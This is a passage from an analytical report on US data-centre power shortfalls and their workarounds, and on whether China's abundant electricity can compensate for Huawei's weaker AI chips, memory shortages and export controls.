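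Smith and colleagues estimate that the chips would use 649 TWh if all of them were plugged in. They do not model whether the grid can supply that power, so their estimate does not indicate how much of the demand will go unmet.

### Why connection requests exaggerate demand

Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that large customers in Texas were requesting 63 GW of grid connections at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025. By August 2026 the total had passed 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Capital alone no longer clears a site*. The requests for Texan data centres alone are nearly three times the 148 GW of connections that Smith and colleagues expect all American data centres to need in 2030.

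Much of the difference comes from duplicate requests, which Thomas calls "phantom projects" in a passage quoted by the American Public Power Association. A utility can't easily tell whether a company has applied elsewhere. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit that requires developers to disclose who owns each project, how much power it needs and whether it will generate its own. The bank Morgan Stanley expected the audit to delay some projects but not to reveal a collapse in demand.

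Some of the largest grid operators expect a shortfall of dozens of gigawatts within ten years, according to S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2026). Any such projection that counts every request for power will be too high, because some requests are duplicates. But the operators have reason to worry even without the duplicates, since Goldman Sachs found that eight of the 13 regional grids already had critically thin reserves in 2025.

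### Morgan Stanley's shortfall

The best-known estimate of the power shortfall for US data centres is Morgan Stanley's figure of 44 GW, from November 2025. According to Aigazine, a technology website, the estimate assumes that data centres would need 69 GW between 2025 and 2028. Projects with their own generation would supply 10 GW and spare grid capacity another 15 GW, which leaves 44 GW.

The bank has revised the figure several times.

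| Estimate | Period | Shortfall before workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | To 2028 | 44 GW |
| December 2025 | 2025–2028 | 47 GW |
| Undated, on the bank's website | To 2028 | about 49 GW |
| August 2026 | 2026–2028 | 38 GW |

The December increase followed higher estimates of chip sales, according to *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025). The latest figure covers a shorter period, so the drop to 38 GW may not mean the shortage has eased. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*, the source of the 49 GW figure, puts data centre demand at 74 GW by 2028. Smith and colleagues don't expect average draw to reach that level until 2030, although the bank may be counting capacity instead.

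All four figures leave out ways to get power without waiting in the grid queue. *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) reported that including these cut the 44 GW shortfall to about 13 GW, about a fifth of the 69 GW that data centres would need. A shortage of that size would delay many projects, but most of the planned computing would still get power. Webster and Willey also think a short-term shortfall is likely.

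The smaller figure depends on workarounds supplying about 31 GW by 2028.

### On-site gas

Most developers who avoid the queue burn gas on site. Thomas, who runs the energy data company Cleanview, found 59 American data centres that together planned about 90 GW of their own generation. In mid-2026 only about 2 GW was running, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites. Another 36% of the planned capacity had permits, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later. Even 13 GW would be less than half of the 31 GW needed under Morgan Stanley's estimate, with one year left to supply the rest.

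Other counts of planned capacity are higher, but they do not change the outlook much. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 114 GW planned worldwide, nearly all of it in the United States, and again only 2 GW running. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that the research group Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW planned at American data centres, half of the 378 GW of gas power planned nationwide. Developers have historically finished about 30% of the gas plants they proposed. At that rate, the nationwide plans would yield about 11 GW a year over a decade, slightly more than the yearly average from 2005 to 2024. Thomas expects developers to finish only 20% to 25% this time, because so many of the plants depend on uncertain data centres.

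The most efficient gas plants, called combined-cycle plants, are also the hardest to get. They use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, is already selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects the company to be effectively sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. New contracts cost 10% to 20% more than a year earlier. The company is expanding its factories to make 30 GW of gas equipment a year by 2030, which is too late for chips that arrive in 2027.

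Data centre developers therefore buy smaller machines, such as turbines derived from jet engines, piston engines, and fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. GE Vernova says it can install its trailer-mounted turbine in 14 days. xAI relied on rented mobile generators to start its Memphis site quickly. But the supply of these machines is limited too. Bloom Energy, the main maker of the fuel cells, could produce 1 GW a year in mid-2026, while a single OpenAI site in New Mexico is due to use 2.45 GW.

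A data centre building without chips normally costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Abilene site, puts its own cost at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year. At Crusoe's cost, on-site gas therefore pays for itself only if it lets the data centre open most of a year earlier, or earlier still once running costs are subtracted.

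On-site generation may not have saved time at Abilene. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in a record 12 months, but later ones fell behind, and power and cooling faults shut the site down for days at a time in its first winter. Amazon began building its New Carlisle campus for Anthropic at about the same time. That campus draws its power from the grid, and it passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. But the grid at New Carlisle had spare capacity, which a developer in Northern Virginia cannot count on.

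Gas plants also need permits and pipelines. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a pipeline to OpenAI's site in the state. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for 400 MW of gas engines. Seven of the nine blocks of computing it owes Microsoft under a $17.4 billion contract depend on those engines.

Several companies treat on-site gas as a temporary source of power until they can get it from the grid. Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, will run on 813 small generators for five years before the local utility seeks to connect them to the grid. The generators could then provide backup power, which would recover some of their cost.

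### Solar power with batteries

A study from November 2026 suggests that developers may be choosing the wrong kind of on-site power. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared off-grid solar, off-grid gas and an ordinary grid connection at 4,317 locations across the mainland United States. Their model site has 100,000 H100 chips, trains AI models around the clock and draws up to about 131 MW. The comparison has three steps:

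1. *Demand.* They calculate the site's power use for every hour of the year from measurements of AI training and the local weather, which determines how much cooling it needs.
2. *Design.* For each location they find the cheapest solar and gas systems that can meet the site's full demand in 99% of hours. The solar systems use batteries at night, and the gas plants have diesel backup.
3. *Delay.* They add $2.40, the market rent for an H100, for every hour that each chip waits for power. Dividing the total cost by the electricity delivered over the system's life gives a cost per kilowatt-hour that includes the wait.

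Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, but most data centres distribute alternating current and convert it several times. In a comparison of two ways to wire a solar site, using direct current throughout cut the cost by 18% on average.

| | Time until power | Cost of energy alone, per kWh | Cheapest once delay counts | Cheapest if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 2 years | 27 cents in West Texas | 85% of locations | 56% |
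| Gas with diesel backup | 4 years | 25 to 30 cents for small plants, near grid prices for large ones | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | 5.5 cents in Houston | 15% | 9% |

Solar power's advantage is its speed, since the grid is usually cheapest when delay costs nothing. At 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about 16% to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model site. Solar also gets much more expensive in places with long cloudy spells, because the batteries have to last through them. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same yearly sunshine, but power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

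The result depends heavily on the price of delay. At $2.40 an hour each, 100,000 idle chips lose $2.1 billion a year. Spread over the electricity the site uses in its lifetime, that loss adds nearly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for each year of waiting. This is about the difference in cost between solar power in West Texas and grid power in Houston, so solar has to be ready at least a year sooner to be the cheaper choice.

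Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW site $543 million. Scaled to 131 MW, this is about $0.80 per chip-hour, a third of the value that Newkirk and colleagues use. Newkirk and colleagues report that solar and the grid break even at the median location when a chip-hour is valued at $1.61, so at $0.80 the grid would be the better choice in most of the country. The higher value suits a company whose chips are already in storage, while the lower one suits a company that can still postpone its order, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume.

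The waiting times are uncertain too. Newkirk and colleagues had no good data on how long data centres wait for a grid connection, so they used the waiting times of power plants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 30 months for an American data centre, which would make solar only six months faster. On the other hand, the study's grid price leaves out any new lines and substations the site would need, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

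Nobody has yet built such a site at this scale. Some of the safety equipment for large direct-current systems is not on the market, and the panels need hundreds or thousands of acres. Thomas found that even developers who promise clean energy nearly always build gas first. The study makes a good case for solar in the south-west, where long cloudy spells are rare, but its figure of 85% is too high for companies that can delay their chip purchases.

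### Nuclear plants

Technology companies have signed many contracts for nuclear power, but few of them will add electricity before 2030. Meta's largest deal covers 2.1 GW from plants that already exist. If those reactors would have kept running anyway, the contract changes who gets the power without increasing the supply. A data centre that connects directly to an existing plant can still get power sooner, but the plant's former customers then need electricity from elsewhere.

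Restarting closed reactors adds supply. Owners have announced restarts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, which have a combined capacity of about 2.2 GW. That is comparable to all the on-site generation now running at data centres, but few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

New reactors will take longer. Oklo, a company developing small reactors, plans a 1.2 GW campus for Meta that could start around 2030. The developer Fermi America has announced four large reactors in Texas, but they are years from permits, and the company's first 2 GW will come entirely from gas.

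### Flexible demand

Data centres could also connect sooner by agreeing to use less power in the hours when the grid is most strained. In February 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* that the American grid had room for nearly 100 GW of new demand on those terms. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that cover about 95% of the national peak, and treated each region's highest past summer and winter peaks as the most its existing system could serve. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would exceed those limits.

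The grid had room for 76 GW of new demand if the new customers were willing to give up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. In the 0.5% case, they had to cut back in about 177 hours a year, for roughly two hours at a time, and usually by only part of their load.

Losing 0.5% of output would cost a data centre $50 million to $60 million per gigawatt a year at Thomas's estimate of revenue, much less than the $10 billion or more per gigawatt it would forgo if it were delayed by a year. Newkirk and colleagues likewise found no location where the extra computing would justify the cost of raising an off-grid site's reliability from 99% to 99.9%.

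Norris and colleagues estimated how much the power plants could supply, but did not check whether local lines and transformers could carry it. Their 98 GW is therefore an upper limit, not a forecast of how much could connect.

Since then, companies and states have tried the idea on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours while keeping the most urgent work running. Google signed contracts with two utilities that year to reduce AI work when demand peaks. Texas made flexibility compulsory in June 2025, with a law that lets the grid operator disconnect customers of more than 75 MW in an emergency. Thomas thinks the law may have encouraged developers to build their own generation, which suggests some would rather pay for a power plant than risk disconnection.

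Training suits such arrangements because a company can pause it, save its progress and resume later. Services that answer users can't pause, but batteries could keep them running through a two-hour cut in grid power. In March 2026 Michigan's regulator approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts to help power an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global. Of all the workarounds, flexible demand with batteries has the largest potential and needs the least new generation, but it still requires a grid connection and a utility willing to offer faster service in return.

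### What companies have built

Stargate, the $500 billion programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, shows how far construction lags behind announcements. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that its seven American sites were due to exceed 9 GW by 2029 but that only 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in Abilene. The survey first reported 0.6 GW, but Epoch AI halved the figure after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of computing equipment was running (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). Epoch AI also moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

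Abilene then grew quickly, so the delay there amounted to only months. In November it had 824 MW of computing equipment, which corresponds to about 1.2 GW with cooling and losses, the site's full planned size.

The other six sites still have to supply more than 8 GW in about two years. Cleanview reports that builders at the New Mexico site were still laying foundations seven months after work began, whereas Crusoe finished its first building shell in Abilene within six months of clearing the land. Most of the six are due at the end of 2028, and a delay like Abilene's would push them into 2029.

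Shortages have not stopped the largest sites from growing. The record for computing capacity at a single site rose from 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to about 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held the record during that period. But these are the best-financed projects in the country, and smaller companies may be waiting longer.

There is good evidence that some chips have stood idle, but no reliable count of them. Part of the evidence is Nadella's remark about Microsoft's inventory. Thomas also reports that in 2025 Crusoe's chief executive told the turbine maker Boom Supersonic that Crusoe had bought every turbine it could get and still had racks of chips it could not power. Crusoe then ordered 29 turbines from Boom, which had never sold one for power generation.

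Forecasts based on chip shipments cannot show how many chips are idle, because they count chips in a warehouse as if they were running. A better measure would compare chip deliveries with metered power use at individual sites, but companies rarely publish either. The known cases are consistent with a power shortage that delays the use of chips by months at particular companies, but they don't show that a large share of America's chips is idle.

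### Household bills and local opposition

Even with enough equipment, developers need communities to accept their data centres. A common objection is that data centres raise household bills. A report for Virginia's legislature, cited by Newkirk and colleagues, found that a typical household could end up paying $37 more a month. Webster and Willey's comparison of state prices suggests that such increases are avoidable if data centres pay for the equipment they need.

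In July 2026 Virginia's regulator ordered the utility Dominion Energy to charge large new customers for the substations and lines built specifically for them. In Ohio, data centres served by the utility AEP must, for 12 years, pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, whether or not they use it. These rules protect households and also discourage speculative requests, because a developer can no longer reserve power at several sites almost for free.

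Residents object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland as well as the effect on bills. Morgan Stanley told investors in August 2026 that money alone no longer secures a site. It found that opposition grows faster than project size, which is a problem for companies that want gigawatt campuses. New York has a regulatory threshold at 50 MW. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a site, has banned future data centres.

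Opponents of data centres also won nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states on 3 November 2026, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A local ban usually moves a project instead of ending it, but each move causes delay, and residents of the places with spare power may not want data centres.

### Federal energy policy

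The federal government wants data centres built quickly but has favoured some sources of power over others. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the equipment that powers them. The order named gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, but not wind or solar. Faster federal permits also solve only part of the problem, because states and towns make most land-use decisions. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect Washington to impose a national moratorium on data centres, and thinks the main constraint is local decisions that federal policy cannot control.

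A tax law passed in the same month withdrew support from wind and solar power. Projects that start construction after 4 July 2026 get the main tax credits only if they are running by the end of 2027. That makes solar power more expensive just as gas turbines are selling out. Wind and solar still make up about 80% of the carbon-free capacity that four of the largest technology companies are contracting for, according to S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*.

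Cleanview reported in December 2025 that developers had cancelled 1,891 American power projects that year, totalling 266 GW, 93% of it clean energy. The tax law probably contributed, but developers also routinely drop projects when they learn what a grid connection will cost, so the total is not a measure of the law's effect.

The president can change how quickly federal agencies handle permits, but only Congress can restore the tax credits. The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027, and a solar project that begins then will have less than a year to qualify under current law.

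## Whether plentiful electricity can make up for weaker chips

Chinese companies have plenty of electricity but too few good chips, so an obvious approach is to link many weaker chips and accept a bigger electricity bill. Huawei showed in 2025 that this works for a single machine. Doing it across the country would require China to make the weaker chips in very large numbers, which it can't yet do.

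### CloudMatrix against Nvidia's rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they act as one computer. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 compared with one GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Chips | 5.3 times as many |
| Compute (16-bit calculations) | Almost double |
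| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth (speed of moving data to and from memory) | 2.1 times |
| Power | 4.1 times |
| Power per unit of compute | 2.5 times |

Each Ascend is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's chips, but the larger number of Ascends more than makes up for this. The extra electricity is affordable. In Epoch AI's model of an American site, electricity is 7% of the total cost, so using 2.5 times as much for the same computing would raise the total by about 10%, and by less at Chinese electricity prices. The site would also need more cooling and larger transformers.

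The machine fills 16 racks and needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between racks. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip machine, then dropped it because it was expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei has more reason to accept those drawbacks. Its chairman Eric Xu said in 2025 that the aim was to meet demand with the manufacturing processes available in mainland China, according to Verdict.

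Huawei's next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that it covers about 1,000 square metres and delivers 8 exaflops, or 8 million trillion calculations a second. About 4,000 H100s would match that speed, so each Ascend 950 is roughly half as fast as an H100. In September 2026 Huawei said it had deployed over 1,000 of the 910C machines and that the 950 version was in large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

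In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao argues that Huawei should be judged by its systems rather than its individual chips. This is reasonable for a job that fits on one machine. But linking chips doesn't increase the supply of them, and each SuperPoD uses 8,192.

### Scaling up Horinger

With equal power, Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, would have only 40% of the compute of Colossus 2 in the United States, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* points out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 and 170 MW of IT power, which is the power for computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 had about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger has about 7% of the compute and uses 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, about 2.5 times the 0.85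 kW at Colossus 2.

To match Colossus 2 with the same equipment, Huawei would have to multiply everything at Horinger by 13.7.

| | Horinger now | Horinger scaled up | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 2.3 GW | China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025 |
| Electricity at full power all year | 1.5 TWh | 20 TWh | 0.2% of China's generation in 2025 |
| Ascend 910C chips | 105,000 | 1.4 million | Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026 |
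| Cost | $6.4 billion | $88 billion | Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion |

China's electricity demand grew by 20 TWh about every two weeks in 2025. Cooling and losses could raise the scaled-up site's peak to 3.3 GW and its yearly use to 29 TWh, which is still less than 0.3% of China's generation. Delivering 3.3 GW to one place would require new substations and perhaps new lines, but companies have already committed to several times that much in nearby Ulanqab.

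The site would run short of chips before it ran short of electricity. It would need about 1.6 times as many 910Cs as Huawei had sold to all its customers by March. Supplying the site's compute would take about 15 months of Huawei's entire production at the 2026 rate.

Cost is a more serious obstacle than electricity, though the $88 billion estimate is weak. Epoch AI's figures for both sites come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which suggests it applied the same rate to each. If so, the estimate doesn't reflect what Huawei pays for its own chips, and a site built by Huawei could be considerably cheaper.

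### What satellites can and cannot show

Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at Horinger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how Epoch AI estimated them:

1. *Power.* From satellite images, the researchers measured the cooling units on four buildings and calculated how much heat they could remove. This gave 286 MW of IT power. They then assumed that the racks were 76% full, the reported rate for the area, which leaves about 217 MW.
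2. *Operation.* They looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured traces in the images that show that fans are turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, with 170 MW between them.
3. *Chips.* They assumed that the buildings contained the mix of chips that Huawei was selling four months before each one opened. This gave 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.
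4. *Compute.* They counted each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's own specifications.

Xataka reports that the site's substation can deliver 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW. Both figures also fit the power estimate. The type of chip is harder to check because it can't be seen from above.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. If the power estimate is right and the true figure is 36,000, matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency would take 5.3 GW and about 46 TWh a year, 0.4% of China's generation. It would also take about 1.5 million 910Cs, at 0.76 of an H100 each, a number that hardly depends on the estimates for Horinger.

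Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye think two others probably match or slightly exceed it, and an Epoch AI dataset lists an Alibaba site at Zhangbei with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Even that site would have only 12% of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but it expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,824,000 a year earlier, so Horinger's size relative to Colossus 2 would barely change.

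### Manufacturing and yield

SMIC, the Chinese company that makes chips for Huawei, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it can fit only about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to a study of Huawei's plans by Epoch AI. TSMC in Taiwan fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC on a similar process. This share is called the yield, and it falls quickly as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the yield for a chip of another size is roughly:

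*Yield = 0.7 to the power of (area ÷ 137)*

That gives a yield of 12% for an AI chip of 800 square millimetres. Shrinking a chip from 665 to 400 square millimetres would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. Huawei made that cut to each of the two computing chips in its processor when it moved from the 910C to the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because TSMC had made many of the earlier chips and SMIC would have to make most of the new ones.

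This would explain why the chips on Huawei's roadmap for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, which McGuire took as a sign that SMIC was struggling. SemiAnalysis had found earlier that every 910B and 910C that the American government and others had examined contained silicon from TSMC. Past sales of these chips are therefore a poor guide to what China can make by itself.

### The memory shortage

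The tightest limit is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. South Korean companies made most of the HBM in Huawei's chips, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in volume. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by calculating how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
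| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the export ban, with smuggled HBM stretching the stock |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has adapted its chip designs to the shortage. The 950PR, which has slower memory, is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. The 950DT is better suited to writing the answer, which requires fetching data from memory repeatedly.

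The estimate for smuggled memory is the weakest. Epoch AI assumed that unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue came from smuggling, and divided the excess revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. But an error in this estimate would change the total only modestly, and the overall figure matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

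### Networking and software

A bigger machine also spends more time moving data. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all of them are sending at once. The figure for CloudMatrix is 400. The SuperPoD is rated at 1,000 per chip, but this is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data going to distant chips has to pass through shared links, which may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this slows the machine down.

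Some work suits such a network. Many recent models consist of numerous "experts", only a few of which handle each piece of text, and a large machine can spread them over many chips. The chips exchange frequent but tiny messages, so the narrower links matter less. Epoch AI also calculates that the 950DT may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though less than a third as much compute. Plentiful electricity should therefore make up for weaker chips better in answering users than in training.

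Software widens the gap. Programmers have had much longer to refine CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers often describe as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. According to McGuire, DeepSeek found that a 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.9 million chips instead of 1.5 million.

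This disadvantage may shrink, because the scarcity of Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers a reason to fix Huawei's software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Better software would get more out of each chip, but Huawei would still have to make enough of them.

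### How much Huawei and Nvidia produce

McGuire estimated production by multiplying published estimates of chip numbers by the processing power in each company's roadmap, and his generous case doubles the number of Huawei chips. Epoch AI instead started from the supply of memory.

| Estimate | Huawei chips (millions) | Nvidia chips (millions) | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
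| McGuire, middle case | 0.4 in 2025, 1 in 2026, 2 in 2027 | 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1 | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, generous case | 0.8, 2 and 4 | 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1 | 5%, 4% and 2% |
| Epoch AI | 0.8 in 2025, 1.5 in 2026 | 4.5 and 5.9 | Under 4% in 2026, at most 6% |

Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 equals McGuire's generous case, so Huawei made more chips than most analysts had expected, but its share of compute was still tiny. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both are based partly on the companies' roadmaps and on work by SemiAnalysis. However, Huawei's output would have to be many times higher than either estimate to change the conclusion.

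Neither comparison includes the two countries' other chip designers, and adding them would probably widen the gap. McGuire estimates that Google's chips in 2025 had 34% of the computing power of Nvidia's, while those of Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei, would have at most about 12% of Huawei's.

Judging by Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, all of Huawei's 2026 chips together would need only about 2 to 3 GW of IT power. In September 2026 Huawei shelved the global rollout of its AI chips because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*), and more power plants would not have helped it do so.

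Epoch AI forecasts what Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and that Huawei will get 65% of the output. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, around 1% of Nvidia's production.

By 2028, however, more of the gap would come from Huawei's weaker chips and less from its shortage of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. More memory alone would therefore help Huawei less by then. Huawei's output would compare somewhat better in memory bandwidth, which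 matters more for answering users, at 3.2% of Nvidia's.

### Export controls and their gaps

American controls reach almost every stage of this supply chain.

| Input | Restriction | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Since October 2022, no sales above set levels of performance, apart from Nvidia's H200 under the policy announced in December 2025 | Smugglers probably moved tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024 |
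| Manufacturing abroad | Foreign factories may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies | Huawei got about 2.9 million pieces of silicon from TSMC through another company |
| HBM | No sales of separate memory stacks under rules issued in December 2024 | Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks beforehand, and some memory still arrives inside other products |
| Chipmaking tools | No sales of the most advanced lithography machines and some other equipment | SMIC still buys many foreign tools, and most machines for bonding stacked chips are legal |

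According to Patel and colleagues, a company packages HBM with a cheap, simple chip, which makes the memory legal to ship to China. Buyers there can then melt the solder and remove the memory. The researchers suspect that suppliers use weak solder on purpose to make this easier.

Smuggling would have to grow enormously for Huawei to match Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

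Legal sales could matter much more. The three million H200s in McGuire's scenario would provide more than three times as much compute as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Buying them would also be the easiest way for China to turn its spare electricity into AI computing.

US permission to export chips doesn't guarantee sales, though. Nvidia sold none of its weaker H20 chips in China in its second quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, and the Chinese government later blocked imports of them. McGuire thinks the block was a negotiating tactic. The H200 policy doesn't cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and President Trump declined to allow even a weakened version. In September 2026, City News Service still described advanced Nvidia chips as forbidden on the Chinese mainland. Chinese companies can get around some of these limits by renting computing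 abroad.

### What could change after 2028

Huawei plans a new AI chip every year, and Epoch AI compares its roadmap with Nvidia's.

| Year | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | Rubin |
| 2027 | Ascend 960, twice as powerful | Rubin continues |
| 2028 | Ascend 970, twice as powerful again and close to Nvidia's B200 from 2024 | Feynman, probably with stacked layers of logic |
| 2029 | Ascend 980 | |
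| 2030 | Ascend 990, the first with stacked logic | Possibly Feynman's successor |
| 2031 | Stacked chips as dense as a 1.4-nanometre process | |

Huawei now expects to launch its 960 chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Epoch AI had calculated that Nvidia's best chip in 2027 would be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's 950. It would be about 9 times as powerful as the 960. But launching early doesn't give Huawei the memory it needs to make the 960 in large numbers.

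The plan for 2030 depends on LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking layers of circuits to fit more into the same area without better lithography. Huawei reports that the technique raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. AI chips are much harder to stack because they give off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip. Both layers also have to work. At the yields calculated earlier, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with only 1% to 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre AI chips.

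China could also learn to make the advanced lithography machines it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype, with the first working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI doesn't expect these machines to contribute until after 2030.

A commenter in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it may have mastered the machines by then while power shortages hold America back. This is the most plausible form of Musk's argument, since it assumes China has time to fix its chip supply first.

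In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, China produces 18 times as much HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Running them at Horinger's efficiency would take 25 to 38 GW of IT power, so cheap and plentiful electricity would be a real advantage. But Huawei's output would equal only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. More than four-fifths of Nvidia's output would have to go unused for Huawei's to match the rest, whereas Morgan Stanley put the American power shortfall, after workarounds, at about a fifth of demand.

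That shortfall could grow. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia might make in 2028 would need about 85 GW, more than Smith and colleagues expect all American data centres to draw on average in 2030. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its predecessor, which would cut the figure to about 16 GW. How serious the American power problem is in 2028 depends heavily on whether Rubin achieves that gain in practice.

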